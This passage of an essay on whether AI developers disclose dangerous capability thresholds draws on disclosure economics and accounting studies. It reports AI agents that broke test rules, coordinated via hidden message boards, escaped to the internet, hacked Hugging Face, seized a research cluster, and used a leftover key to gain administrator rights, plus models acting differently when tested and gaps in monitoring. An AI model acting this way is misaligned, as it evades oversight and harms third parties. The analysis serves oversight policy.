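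The duty discourages testing in two ways. A company can no longer hide a bad result, and outsiders no longer suspect a company that has no result. If the company also had to spend $20 million on safeguards after finding that a threshold was crossed, testing would cost it another $6 million on average.

In this example, no company tests under the duty, so the silent companies are hiding nothing, even though 30% of them have dangerous models. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, the duty reduces testing but may not end it, because a firm can still use the result to set its price. They find that either rule can be better for the public.

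An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people investigate too much, and that sellers should have to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure does not give the best outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. AI companies usually do, because they have watched the model in training.

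A safety framework is a weak version of the mandatory disclosure rule. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can find out whether a firm has results, for example by questioning people under oath. Nobody enforces a voluntary framework that way, so a company tempted to break its promise could also run the test and hide the result.

### Making ignorance expensive

A penalty for not testing can reverse the result. In the example, a company under mandatory disclosure loses $10 million by testing, so it will test if it expects to lose more by not testing. If regulators catch only one in five companies that skip the test, the fine has to exceed $50 million. The company must then publish what it finds, whether good or bad.

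Polinsky and Shavell consider liability for harm instead. If a firm must compensate its customers for all harm, however careful it was, the customers don't need to worry about the risk. The firm then gains nothing by hiding the risk, and both disclosure rules lead to the same amount of testing. Liability only for careless manufacture doesn't have this effect, because firms in the model take enough care to avoid it. Full liability would work less well for AI than in the model, since most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers.

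A regulator can also order particular tests, but only ones it has thought of. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI company could likewise run every required test without trying the attack that would show that its model had crossed a threshold.

### Choosing an easy test

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who privately picks a test, sees the result, and either publishes it or claims that the test gave no answer. Outsiders learn which test the seller picked only if the seller publishes the result.

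They find that such sellers favour simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. In the earlier example, safety margins range evenly from 0 to 1. If a test gives a clear result 80% of the time, outsiders' estimates would be most accurate with a pass mark of about 0.57. But if outsiders expect companies to use that test, they will estimate silent companies' average margin at 0.35, because some of those companies have fairly safe models that narrowly failed. A company can then secretly switch to a test with a pass mark of 0.35. Outsiders think less of a pass on the easier test, but the company passes more often, and if it fails and stays silent, it looks no worse than other silent companies. Its average valuation rises from 0.5 to about 0.52.

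Outsiders who understand this will expect easier tests and judge silence more harshly. The process stops at a pass mark of 0.31, where switching no longer helps.

The seller gains from switching only because the choice of test is secret. A company gives up this advantage if it announces its tests and pass marks before it sees any results. A regulator could also set a higher pass mark. DeMarzo and colleagues add that sellers who privately have good news may choose harder tests to stand out, so it is a good sign if an AI company volunteers for a demanding test.

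AI tests give companies more leeway than this model allows, because in the model outsiders know what a published pass means. In practice, people who read that an AI system "passed", or seemed safe, may not know how hard the testers tried to make it do anything dangerous.

### How honest tests miss a crossing

A company can also try and fail to learn whether a threshold was crossed. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model must turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. According to Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the test's creators reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 120. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July at least one of the company's models had produced a correct answer for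 700 of the tasks, and none had ever done so for the other 198.

The two counts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI pooled all its models and attempts, and some answers may have come from cheating. Still, 120 out of 898 was a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do with more attempts and more time to reason.

Testers may also leave out the conditions that make a model most dangerous. In the July incident, AI agents, which are models that take actions on their own, shared discoveries and divided up work. OpenAI thinks this made them far more capable than any one agent. A company that tests agents one at a time would not see that. OpenAI also later found that its model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This difference is in the model's tendencies rather than its abilities, but a tester who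 used only the normal setup could easily miss the behaviour.

Some behaviour is rare enough that a company can miss it if it runs only a few tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If every run had the same 8% chance of this happening, a company that ran the challenge ten times would have had a 43% chance of never seeing it.

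Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its safety assessments, but thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and far more if the model really is dangerously misaligned. A low score is ambiguous even without any such suspicion. Willison notes that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the newer model was less capable or used less of its capability.

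Other tests become saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test can't distinguish a model just below a threshold from one far above it. ai.rud.is reports that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so the company has to rely more on other measures, which can disagree. According to thezvi, an internal Anthropic model called Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of ability. But on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

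Finally, models change between tests. If a company tests every six months and a crossing is equally likely at any time, it will go unnoticed for three months on average, even if the test is perfect. Publication adds further delay. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July.

### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The main model involved was a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's account shows that the company was slow to work out what was happening.

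| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet, both against the rules of the test | One internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Security staff fixed the service and wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't grasp what the board was |
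| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the board and broke into Hugging Face | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| 16 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the attack, but OpenAI hadn't yet linked it to its own models |
| 19–21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert on 19 July led staff to the link the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

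The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent investigation by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and it left this model out because it had underestimated the model. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, later admitted the mistake in a blog post. If a company closely watches only the models it already believes to be dangerous, it is less likely to discover that it was wrong about the others.

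The ability should not have been a complete surprise. Barry's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out an attack like this. There was also a sign about Astra before OpenAI's August announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from the same family used a leftover signing key to make itself an administrator in a separate test.

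None of this shows that OpenAI avoided testing to escape a duty. It was running a hard test of the relevant ability. The attack also doesn't settle whether the research model had reached the Critical threshold, which requires success against many well-protected systems. Outsiders have had little chance to check. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the main model. OpenAI also excluded the agents' earlier break-outs from the groups' investigation.

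### What Anthropic found in retrospect

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic found that models had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites in three incidents, thezvi reports. It had not noticed at the time. Meta also reported that models had escaped from its test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

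Anthropic took even longer to notice a failure in its safeguards. From their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who rated its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody had any warnings to review. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

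Throughout those eleven months, an honest company could have said that its protections were in place and been wrong about this group of users. Neither failure was a missed threshold, but a company could make the same kind of honest mistake when it says that no threshold has been crossed.

Monitoring only a sample of traffic leaves similar gaps. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checks 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model misbehaves in 100 exchanges and Anthropic picks which exchanges to check at random, it has only an 18% chance of checking at least one of those 100.

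### Does a silent company know?

These cases suggest that ignorance is a plausible explanation for a company's silence, even if the company tests a great deal. How plausible depends on how often companies find out that a threshold was crossed and how often they declare it once they know. The table shows the outcomes for 100 models that have crossed a threshold, using invented rates for both.

| Companies that find out | Of those, share that declare | Crossings declared | Silent companies | Silent companies that know |
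|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| 80 | 90% | 72 | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 75 | 25 (33%) |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 55 | 5 (9%) |

The more honest companies are, the more likely it is that a silent company with a dangerous model doesn't know about the danger. Not knowing makes its silence more forgivable but doesn't reduce the risk, because the company won't add the necessary safeguards if it doesn't know its model has crossed a threshold.

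A company's knowledge is also a matter of degree. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents sending messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the security response in July did not understand what that meant. An outsider could reasonably say that OpenAI knew or that it didn't. Frameworks whose deadlines run from the company's formal determination treat such a company as ignorant until then.

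Companies are probably more likely to notice that a model has crossed a threshold in cyber ability than in biology. They already test coding and hacking skills for commercial reasons, and a successful break-in leaves traces. A trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon is expensive and has little other use, so a company that would rather not know can more easily put it off.

Silence is also less reassuring when a company may not know that it has crossed a threshold. In an earlier example, companies were assumed to declare 90% of cyber crossings, so silence lowered an outsider's estimate of the chance of a crossing from 25% to about 3%. If companies notice only half of their crossings and declare 90% of those, they declare 45% of all crossings, and silence lowers the estimate only to about 15%.

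## How often do companies withhold bad news from investors?

AI companies have made too few declarations about capability thresholds for anyone to measure how often they hide a crossing. Accounting researchers have decades of data on a similar choice, because managers of listed companies often learn about poor earnings or security breaches before investors do and can delay telling them. Their studies suggest that managers hold back bad news, especially the worst of it. But by one leading estimate, about three in four managers who stay silent about earnings have no news to give.

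### Why prices fall more than they rise

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki could not observe what managers knew, so in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009) they looked for signs of delay in how share prices reacted to announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, prices reacted differently to good and bad news, and the researchers concluded that managers delay bad news on average.

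Share prices fell more after bad news than they rose after good news, and the paper infers from this that managers delay bad news. Suppose a company receives news in each of three months, and each piece is worth 2% of its share price. If the news is good, managers let investors know as it comes in. Only the last piece is new at the official announcement in the third month, so the price rises by 2%. If the news is bad, managers hold it all back until the announcement, and the price then falls by about 6%.

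But prices could also react this way if managers hid nothing. Companies may cut dividends only when they are in serious trouble, so the bad news may be bigger than the good news. Investors may also believe bad news more readily, since managers have little reason to invent it. According to the review, the paper rules out four rival explanations but still assumes that investors price news correctly. If investors overreact to bad news, prices will fall too far even when managers disclose it promptly.

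In 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. The gap between the reactions to good and bad news then shrank. This fits the idea that good news had been leaking early, but it doesn't show that companies became quicker to release bad news.

Baginski, Campbell, Hinson and Koo (2018) found that managers still delayed bad news after the rule took effect. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* explains that earlier researchers overstated the rule's effect because they ignored that managers had begun to forecast a range of earnings more often, instead of a single figure. The SMU School of Accountancy, which hosted a seminar on the study, reports that managers no longer delayed bad news when their contracts promised them enough money if they were dismissed. Fear for their jobs therefore seems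 to be part of the reason they delay.

People at an AI company may have similar fears, because concluding that a model has crossed a threshold may delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months.

### Do lawsuits make companies speak up?

Managers sometimes disclose bad news early. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, found that 25% of companies facing very bad earnings news warned investors early, while only 6% of companies facing very good news announced it early. Skinner attributes this to managers' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. An early warning means fewer shareholders buy at too high a price, and those shareholders may sue.

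These figures imply that silence is slightly good news. Companies with very bad news stayed silent 75% of the time and those with very good news 94% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. If an investor thought the news had a 25% chance of being very bad, and otherwise expected it to be very good, silence should lower that estimate only to 21%, because most companies with very bad news also stayed silent.

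Skinner's finding is compatible with companies delaying bad news. A company can withhold bad news for two months and still warn investors shortly before it reports its results, whereas companies with good news rarely announce it early.

It is harder to show that lawsuits cause the warnings. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies disclosed early more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. Skinner's explanation is that managers have more reason to warn investors when the news is worse. Worse news presumably also leads to more lawsuits, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that warnings attract them.

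A 2019 study described by the American Accounting Association gives a cleaner test, using a court decision that made it harder to sue in the United States over shares traded abroad. After the decision, companies with more of their shares on foreign exchanges cut back more on forecasts. This supports Skinner's view that the threat of lawsuits encourages disclosure, though the study covers forecasts in general, not only warnings.

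After a company first lists on a stock market, its early shareholders usually have to hold their shares for some months. Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder (2014) found in *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies* that managers delayed disclosures around the end of this period, which let those shareholders sell at better prices. The delays were more pronounced when venture capitalists owned more of the company, but there were no significant delays when the risk of a lawsuit was high.

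OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards stock market listings in 2026. If either lists, outsiders should be more suspicious than usual of its silence just before early investors can sell, at least about dangers that would lower the share price. If its model crossed a cyber capability threshold and investors expected that to be profitable, the company would have an incentive to disclose it.

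### When investors expect an update

Companies that report on a regular schedule seem less inclined to hold back bad news. Tang, Yao and Zarowin (2015), in *Once Is Not Enough*, examined 37,150 forecasts of annual earnings from 1996 to 2011. In 1996, only 10% of the companies that issued a forecast updated it during the year. After 2006, nearly 90% did, and more than half of all forecasting companies updated every quarter. Companies that updated every quarter released bad news sooner and good news later than companies that never updated.

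Once a company has published a forecast, investors know that it has information, so they react badly if an expected update is missing. Companies seem to understand this, because about a quarter of the updates just repeated the previous forecast.

Companies that choose a regular schedule may already have been more open, so the schedule may not fully explain their openness. Still, an AI company could copy the practice by reporting on every threshold each quarter, even when nothing has changed, so that a missing report would be easy to notice. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come close to this.

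Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, who said they tried not to set precedents for disclosure that they would struggle to maintain. Although they wanted a reputation for openness, some admitted to delaying bad news in the hope that the company's situation would improve and they would never have to release it. An AI company might likewise avoid announcing that a model is below a danger threshold, because people would ask why if it didn't say the same about the next model. If it suspects that a model has crossed a threshold, it might hope that a retest or a revised threshold will make an announcement unnecessary.

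A company that misses a deadline can limit investors' suspicion by explaining why. Rice Business' *No News Is Bad News* describes research in which share prices generally fell when companies delayed their earnings reports, but fell less when the companies explained the delay.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Most of these studies are about delayed disclosure, because companies have to report their earnings eventually. A company that conceals a cyberattack may never have to admit it, which makes cyberattacks a closer parallel to threshold crossings. American companies must disclose attacks that do material damage to their business, but they largely judge for themselves what counts as material.

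*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. It counts an attack as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. The table shows how share prices moved, relative to the market, once investors learned of each attack.

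| What the company did | Attacks | Price change, first 3 trading days | Price change, first 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the attack no later than outsiders discovered it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld the attack until outsiders discovered it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Treated the attack as immaterial after outsiders discovered it | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. Two other measures suggest that companies withheld the worse attacks. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. The companies themselves estimated the damage at 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 of them gave an estimate, and the difference could be due to chance.

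Another possible reason the withheld attacks look worse is that outsiders are more likely to discover a serious hidden attack than a minor one. In that case, the hidden attacks that came to light would be severe even if companies hid minor attacks just as often. Amir and colleagues adjust for differences in discovery rates between industries, but that doesn't solve the problem if discovery depends on how serious the attack was.

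Incentives may help explain which companies withheld attacks. Companies that withheld attacks had about 10 financial analysts following them on average, against 14 for companies that disclosed, so they had less reason to fear discovery. Companies whose top executives held an above-median amount of stock and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. The attacks these companies withheld were also more severe than the ones they disclosed, which was not true of the other companies.

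Some companies may have stayed quiet only to fix the security flaw first, but that becomes less plausible as the weeks pass. When outsiders discovered an attack more than two weeks after the company had, its shares fell by 4.8% over the following month, compared with 1.3% when the gap was shorter. Companies that disclosed an attack late, but did so themselves, suffered no larger fall than those that disclosed promptly.

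In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies withheld news of an attack. This suggests that at least some insiders knew about the attacks and expected the news to matter. Managers were less likely to trade this way when state law clearly required them to report an attack than when they had discretion.

It is less clear whether investors punish the concealment itself. Among the 38 companies in the 2018 study that estimated their damage, those that had withheld news of an attack saw a fall of about 2.3% over three days beyond what the damage explained. But this extra fall disappeared when the researchers used differences in state law to separate the effect of withholding from the severity of the attack. Companies may therefore have had less to fear from being caught than the simple comparison suggests.

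#### Where the 40% comes from

Amir and colleagues also estimate that investors must put the chance of a hidden attack at about 40% before a company discloses one.

The calculation uses Dye's model, in which silence costs a company something because investors suspect bad news and mark down its shares. The markdown equals the chance that investors give to a hidden attack, p, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks, D. A company discloses if its own attack would cost it less than that. At the cut-off, T, the two costs are equal:

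T = p × D, so p = T / D

For D, the researchers use the 3.56% fall that followed the discovery of withheld attacks. They can't observe T, the largest damage that a company would disclose, because the data show only the average damage from disclosed attacks. They therefore assume that disclosed damages are spread evenly between zero and T. The average, 0.72%, is then half of T, so T is 1.44% and p is 1.44/3.56, or about 40%.

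At that level of suspicion, staying silent costs a company 1.44% of its value, so it does better to disclose an attack that would cost it 1% and keep quiet about one that would cost it 3%.

The 40% is the level of suspicion at which a company at the cut-off starts to benefit from disclosing an attack. It is not the share of attacks that companies hide, or the chance that a typical silent company has suffered an attack.

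The figure is also rough. If disclosed damages are not evenly spread, the cut-off could be as low as their average, which would give 20%. Using the companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices gives 69%. The 0.72% fall is also not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data can't rule out a much lower figure.

A more basic problem with the calculation is that it treats the fall in a company's share price as the full damage from the attack. That is right only if investors had not already marked the shares down, but Amir and colleagues describe the 40% as what investors already suspect. These assumptions are more consistent if the 40% is the suspicion investors would form if the company stayed silent, for instance after customers began complaining about stolen card numbers.

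### How much silence is strategic?

A silent manager may be hiding something or may have nothing to say, and researchers can't see which. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimate how often each is the case from companies' annual earnings forecasts. They use structural estimation, which means building a mathematical model of how managers decide whether to disclose and finding the numbers that make its predictions best fit the data. Their model extends Dye's to many years.

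By one estimate, managers face an obstacle to disclosure, such as not having the information, 35% of the time. When nothing prevents disclosure, they withhold information 17% of the time. In 100 typical years, managers would therefore be silent in about 46, 35 because of an obstacle and 11 because they chose to withhold information. They would be hiding something in about 24% of the years in which they were silent.

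This estimate is possible because the model links how often companies are silent to how often they are uninformed. In the earlier example of Dye's model, the share of companies that stayed silent was √(1 − q), where q is the chance that a company knows its safety margin. If a researcher saw 46% of companies stay silent, q would be about 0.79, and about 54% of the silent companies would be withholding what they know.

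That is more than twice the published estimate, though both are based on the same rate of silence. The richer model's estimate differs partly because it assumes that a manager who lacks information one year is likely to lack it the next. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on the model. *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research* (Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic, 2022) warns that most such models are not meant to describe a setting accurately, and that a test of one also tests its technical assumptions.

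An earlier version of the study, by Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic, used quarterly forecasts and gave wider ranges. Managers faced an obstacle 30% to 46% of the time. When they faced none, they withheld information 4.3% to 20.7% of the time. Depending on how one combines these figures, 5% to 33% of silent managers were hiding something. For a third to two thirds of companies, the researchers rejected the idea that managers were choosing strategically when to report.

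*Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018) uses short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, to estimate how much bad news managers privately knew. Where there was more short selling than other factors would explain, companies disclosed less bad news in their forecasts and in the filings they make when something important happens. This is evidence of withholding, but only of news that some investors already suspected.

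The 17% figure is an average over all news, good and bad, so an AI company could be more likely than that to hide a threshold crossing. In Dye's model, the managers who withhold news are those with the worst news. Managers who always hid the worst sixth of their news and published everything else would produce the same 17%. If a crossing belongs in that worst sixth, the model predicts that the company will hide it whenever it can.

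The study also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues find that managers withhold a third less than they otherwise would because they know silence will make investors more sceptical.

### When a whole industry has bad news

If several companies know the same bad news, any one of them can reveal it for all. Outlook Business describes a study by Rogers, Schrand and Zechman of whether competitors tacitly cooperate to keep such news quiet. Out of 735 combinations of industry and year, they found only 11 to 18 likely cases. These were more common in industries where managers received much of their pay in shares. Two years later, signs such as slower sales growth and larger write-offs suggested that the bad news had been real.

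Few companies develop frontier AI, which makes this kind of silence easier to maintain. But staff move between companies, and a developer that has just paid for safeguards has a reason to point out that its competitors' models are equally dangerous. Such cases are rare in other industries, which suggests that outsiders shouldn't assume a conspiracy when every company is quiet.

Public bad news can also lead companies to disclose information they were withholding. Sletten (2012) studied companies whose share prices fell because a competitor had corrected its accounts. Companies whose prices fell further were more likely to issue forecasts that looked good relative to the lower price. This fits the prediction by Acharya and colleagues that bad public news prompts disclosures, which in this case came from companies whose prospects were better than investors had come to fear.

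### The bad news that never surfaced

None of these studies can count bad news that stayed hidden. In the 2018 study, companies disclosed 143 cyberattacks and withheld 47 that outsiders discovered, so they withheld 25% of the known attacks. If outsiders discover one in five withheld attacks, companies withheld about 235, or 62% of all attacks. If outsiders discover one in twenty, companies withheld 87%.

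Amir and colleagues give some idea of the true rate by comparing publicly known breaches with the total that security firms had recorded, mostly without naming the victims. About 38% of breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average across industries, which was therefore about 5%. Many of the unnamed victims were probably private companies with no duty to inform investors, so listed companies may disclose a larger share of their breaches.

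This problem is smaller in earnings studies because every listed company eventually publishes its earnings. Nobody publishes the equivalent for AI models. If a company never releases or mentions a dangerous model, no later document will necessarily show what the company knew.

### What carries over to AI companies?

The findings about cyberattacks apply best to AI capability thresholds. In both cases, the company knows something that outsiders can't easily see, it has discretion in deciding what it must report, and the truth may never come out. Outsiders should expect more concealment where few people are watching and where executives have more money at stake. Companies may hide major threshold crossings as well as minor ones.

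Even the comparison with cyberattacks has limits. Outsiders can learn of an attack from its victims, or sometimes from hackers who boast about it, but a dangerous ability may leave no trace until somebody uses it. On the other hand, a successful attack is rarely good for the victim's business, while crossing a cyber capability threshold can help a company sell its model.

The figures based on share prices apply least well to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet publicly traded in the cases described here. Google and Meta are, but they earn so much from other products that one model crossing a threshold might barely move their shares. The figures therefore don't show that AI companies will disclose a crossing once outsiders put its chance at 40%, but a company may still hold out until outsiders are already quite suspicious.

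Shareholder lawsuits are also a weaker motive for disclosure here, because shareholders sue when they lose money and the victims of a biological attack would mostly be other people. Prosecutors can make up for some of this. Marinovic and Varas (2016) point to Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of cars that accelerated unintentionally. A penalty like that depends on somebody discovering the problem, and in Toyota's case accidents helped reveal it.

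AI companies may therefore volunteer bad news less often than Skinner's 25%. The companies in that study knew that their earnings would come out within weeks, so they could gain little by waiting. Most AI companies have no scheduled date when their bad news will come out.

The estimate that 24% of silent managers are hiding something probably doesn't apply to released models either. It depends on managers having nothing to disclose 35% of the time, but frontier AI companies nearly always test a model before release. If companies lacked usable results only 10% of the time, and still withheld them 17% of the time when they had them, 60% of silent companies would be hiding something. For unreleased models that a company has barely tested, 24% may be the more accurate estimate.

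## What happens when companies judge for themselves whether they crossed a costly line?

A company that has discovered a cyberattack knows it has bad news, but deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, and concluding that it has may be expensive. Accounting rules ask managers for similar judgements, and researchers can sometimes work out later what the answer should have been. In two such settings, only about a third of the companies that probably had bad news reported it, while nearly all did in another setting where the answer was a number that a lender could check.

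### Acquisitions that lost their value

When one company buys another, it often pays more than the other company's individual assets are worth after debts. Accountants record the difference as an asset called goodwill. If the buyer pays $100 million and those assets are worth $60 million after debts, it records $40 million of goodwill.

An American accounting rule from 2001, SFAS 142, requires managers to check regularly whether goodwill has lost value. They first estimate what the business is worth now, and can stop if that is more than its value in the accounts. Otherwise, they subtract the current value of the other assets to find what the goodwill is worth, and write off any loss, which reduces reported profit. Suppose the accounts value a business at $100 million, including $40 million of goodwill. If managers estimate that the business is now worth $85 million and its other assets are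 still worth $60 million, the goodwill is worth $25 million and they write off $15 million. If they estimate that the business is worth $101 million, they write off nothing.

Such a business usually has no market price of its own, so the estimate depends on forecasts, which depend partly on what managers plan to do. Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, point out that if a forecast fails, managers can blame the economy and nobody can easily prove them wrong.

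Ramanna and Watts looked for companies that probably should have written off goodwill because their market value had been below their book value for two years in a row. They found 124 cases from 2003 to 2006. In 69% of them, the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

The optimism of managers who wrote off no goodwill doesn't seem to have been well founded. If they had known something that investors didn't, one would expect them to have bought shares while the price was low, but 24% of their companies were net buyers of their own shares, the same as among companies that did write off goodwill. Insider purchases were also similar, at 22% and 18%. Over the next year, the median share return was 12.4% for companies that wrote off nothing and 13.3% for the others.

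Incentives explain somewhat more. Chief executives had received a cash bonus, which usually depends on profit, at 57% of the companies that wrote off nothing and 39% of the others. Companies also wrote off less if their chief executive had served longer and was therefore more likely to have made the acquisition. The evidence is not strong, because the sample is small and Ramanna and Watts accept a 10% risk of a chance result on each test, whereas many researchers accept only 5%.

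The 69% may also be too high, because a company's market value can fall below its value in the accounts for reasons that don't require a write-off. If only 100 of the 124 companies had really lost goodwill, and these included all 38 that reported a loss, then 62% of those 100 would have failed to report one, which is still a majority.

Outsiders can adapt the share-buying test to AI by checking whether a company acts as if it believes its own all-clear. Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Mythos 5 were a sign that it had doubts about its own.

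### Weak controls that companies called effective

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several accounting scandals. Section 404 requires companies and their auditors to state each year whether the company has effective internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. A company must disclose any "material weakness", the most serious kind of problem, so it has to either admit one or say that its controls work.

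Normally, nobody can tell how many of the companies that report effective controls actually have weak ones. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, got around this by studying companies that later restated their accounts to correct errors traceable to weak controls. Every company in the study therefore had a weakness when it published the wrong figures, but only 32.4% had reported one at the time. The rest had said that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

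Some of these companies may not have known about their weakness. Companies were more likely to report one if their auditors put in more effort, which suggests that others had missed theirs. But they were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for other services, which suggests that incentives mattered too. The 32.4% therefore reflects both how often companies found a weakness and how often they reported the ones they found.

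Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that never restate. The true reporting rate could be higher, because a company that reports a weakness early may fix it before it causes an error. Suppose 100 companies have weak controls and 50 report it. If 30 of those fix the problem in time and all the others restate, a researcher would see 70 companies that restated, 20 of which had reported early. The reporting rate would appear to be 29%, although half of the companies with weak controls had reported them.

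### Did honesty pay?

In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined whether companies suffered for not reporting a weakness. The study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2010, of which 134 had reported a weakness beforehand and 525 had not.

The companies that had reported a weakness in their financial controls generally fared worse, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. They were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit and about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. They were also 15% to 26% more likely to replace their top managers.

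The researchers think this is because a company that has admitted a weakness can't easily claim later that it didn't know. UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) explains that investors who sue over misreporting have to show intent, and an earlier admission helps them do that.

Another explanation is that companies with worse problems were more likely to report them. The researchers adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. When they looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting, they still found no sign that silence was punished more. But they could not adjust for every difference between companies. For example, a board willing to admit a weakness may also be more willing to dismiss a chief executive, which would explain the changes in management but not the lawsuits.

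This seems to conflict with Skinner's view that fear of lawsuits leads managers to warn investors early. But a warning about poor earnings corrects the share price, while a report of weak controls doesn't correct errors in the accounts. Investors may still lose money when an error comes to light, and the report gives them evidence that managers knew of a problem.

An AI company that declares its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold reduces harm if it also adds strong safeguards. But if the safeguards are weak and someone uses the model in an attack, the declaration becomes evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company that fears this has a reason to avoid declarations, especially precautionary ones, which put its doubts on record before it has proof.

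### Staying just inside a loan's limits

Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet, such as keeping its debt below four times its annual earnings. If the borrower breaches a covenant, the lender can demand new terms. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) found that after a breach, companies were more likely to replace their chief executives, invested less and sharply reduced their debt.

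Managers therefore have good reason to stay within their loan limits. In *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, Dichev and Skinner (2002) used a large database of loans to test whether managers take steps to do so, and found clear support. They compared the number of companies just inside a limit with the number just outside. The two counts should be similar if nobody is trying to avoid a breach.

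Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and extended it to 2019. The result generally held, but it was sensitive to how wide a band around the limit they examined. They did not find it for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization).

Poor data may explain that exception. Researchers usually calculate these ratios from standard databases, but each loan contract defines earnings and debt in its own way. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) uses the true ratios and limits, which some companies publish in their filings. Of these observations, 30.0% were in the band just inside the limit and 0.6% were in the band just outside. The gap also appeared for debt relative to EBITDA. The database estimates for the same companies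 showed no gap.

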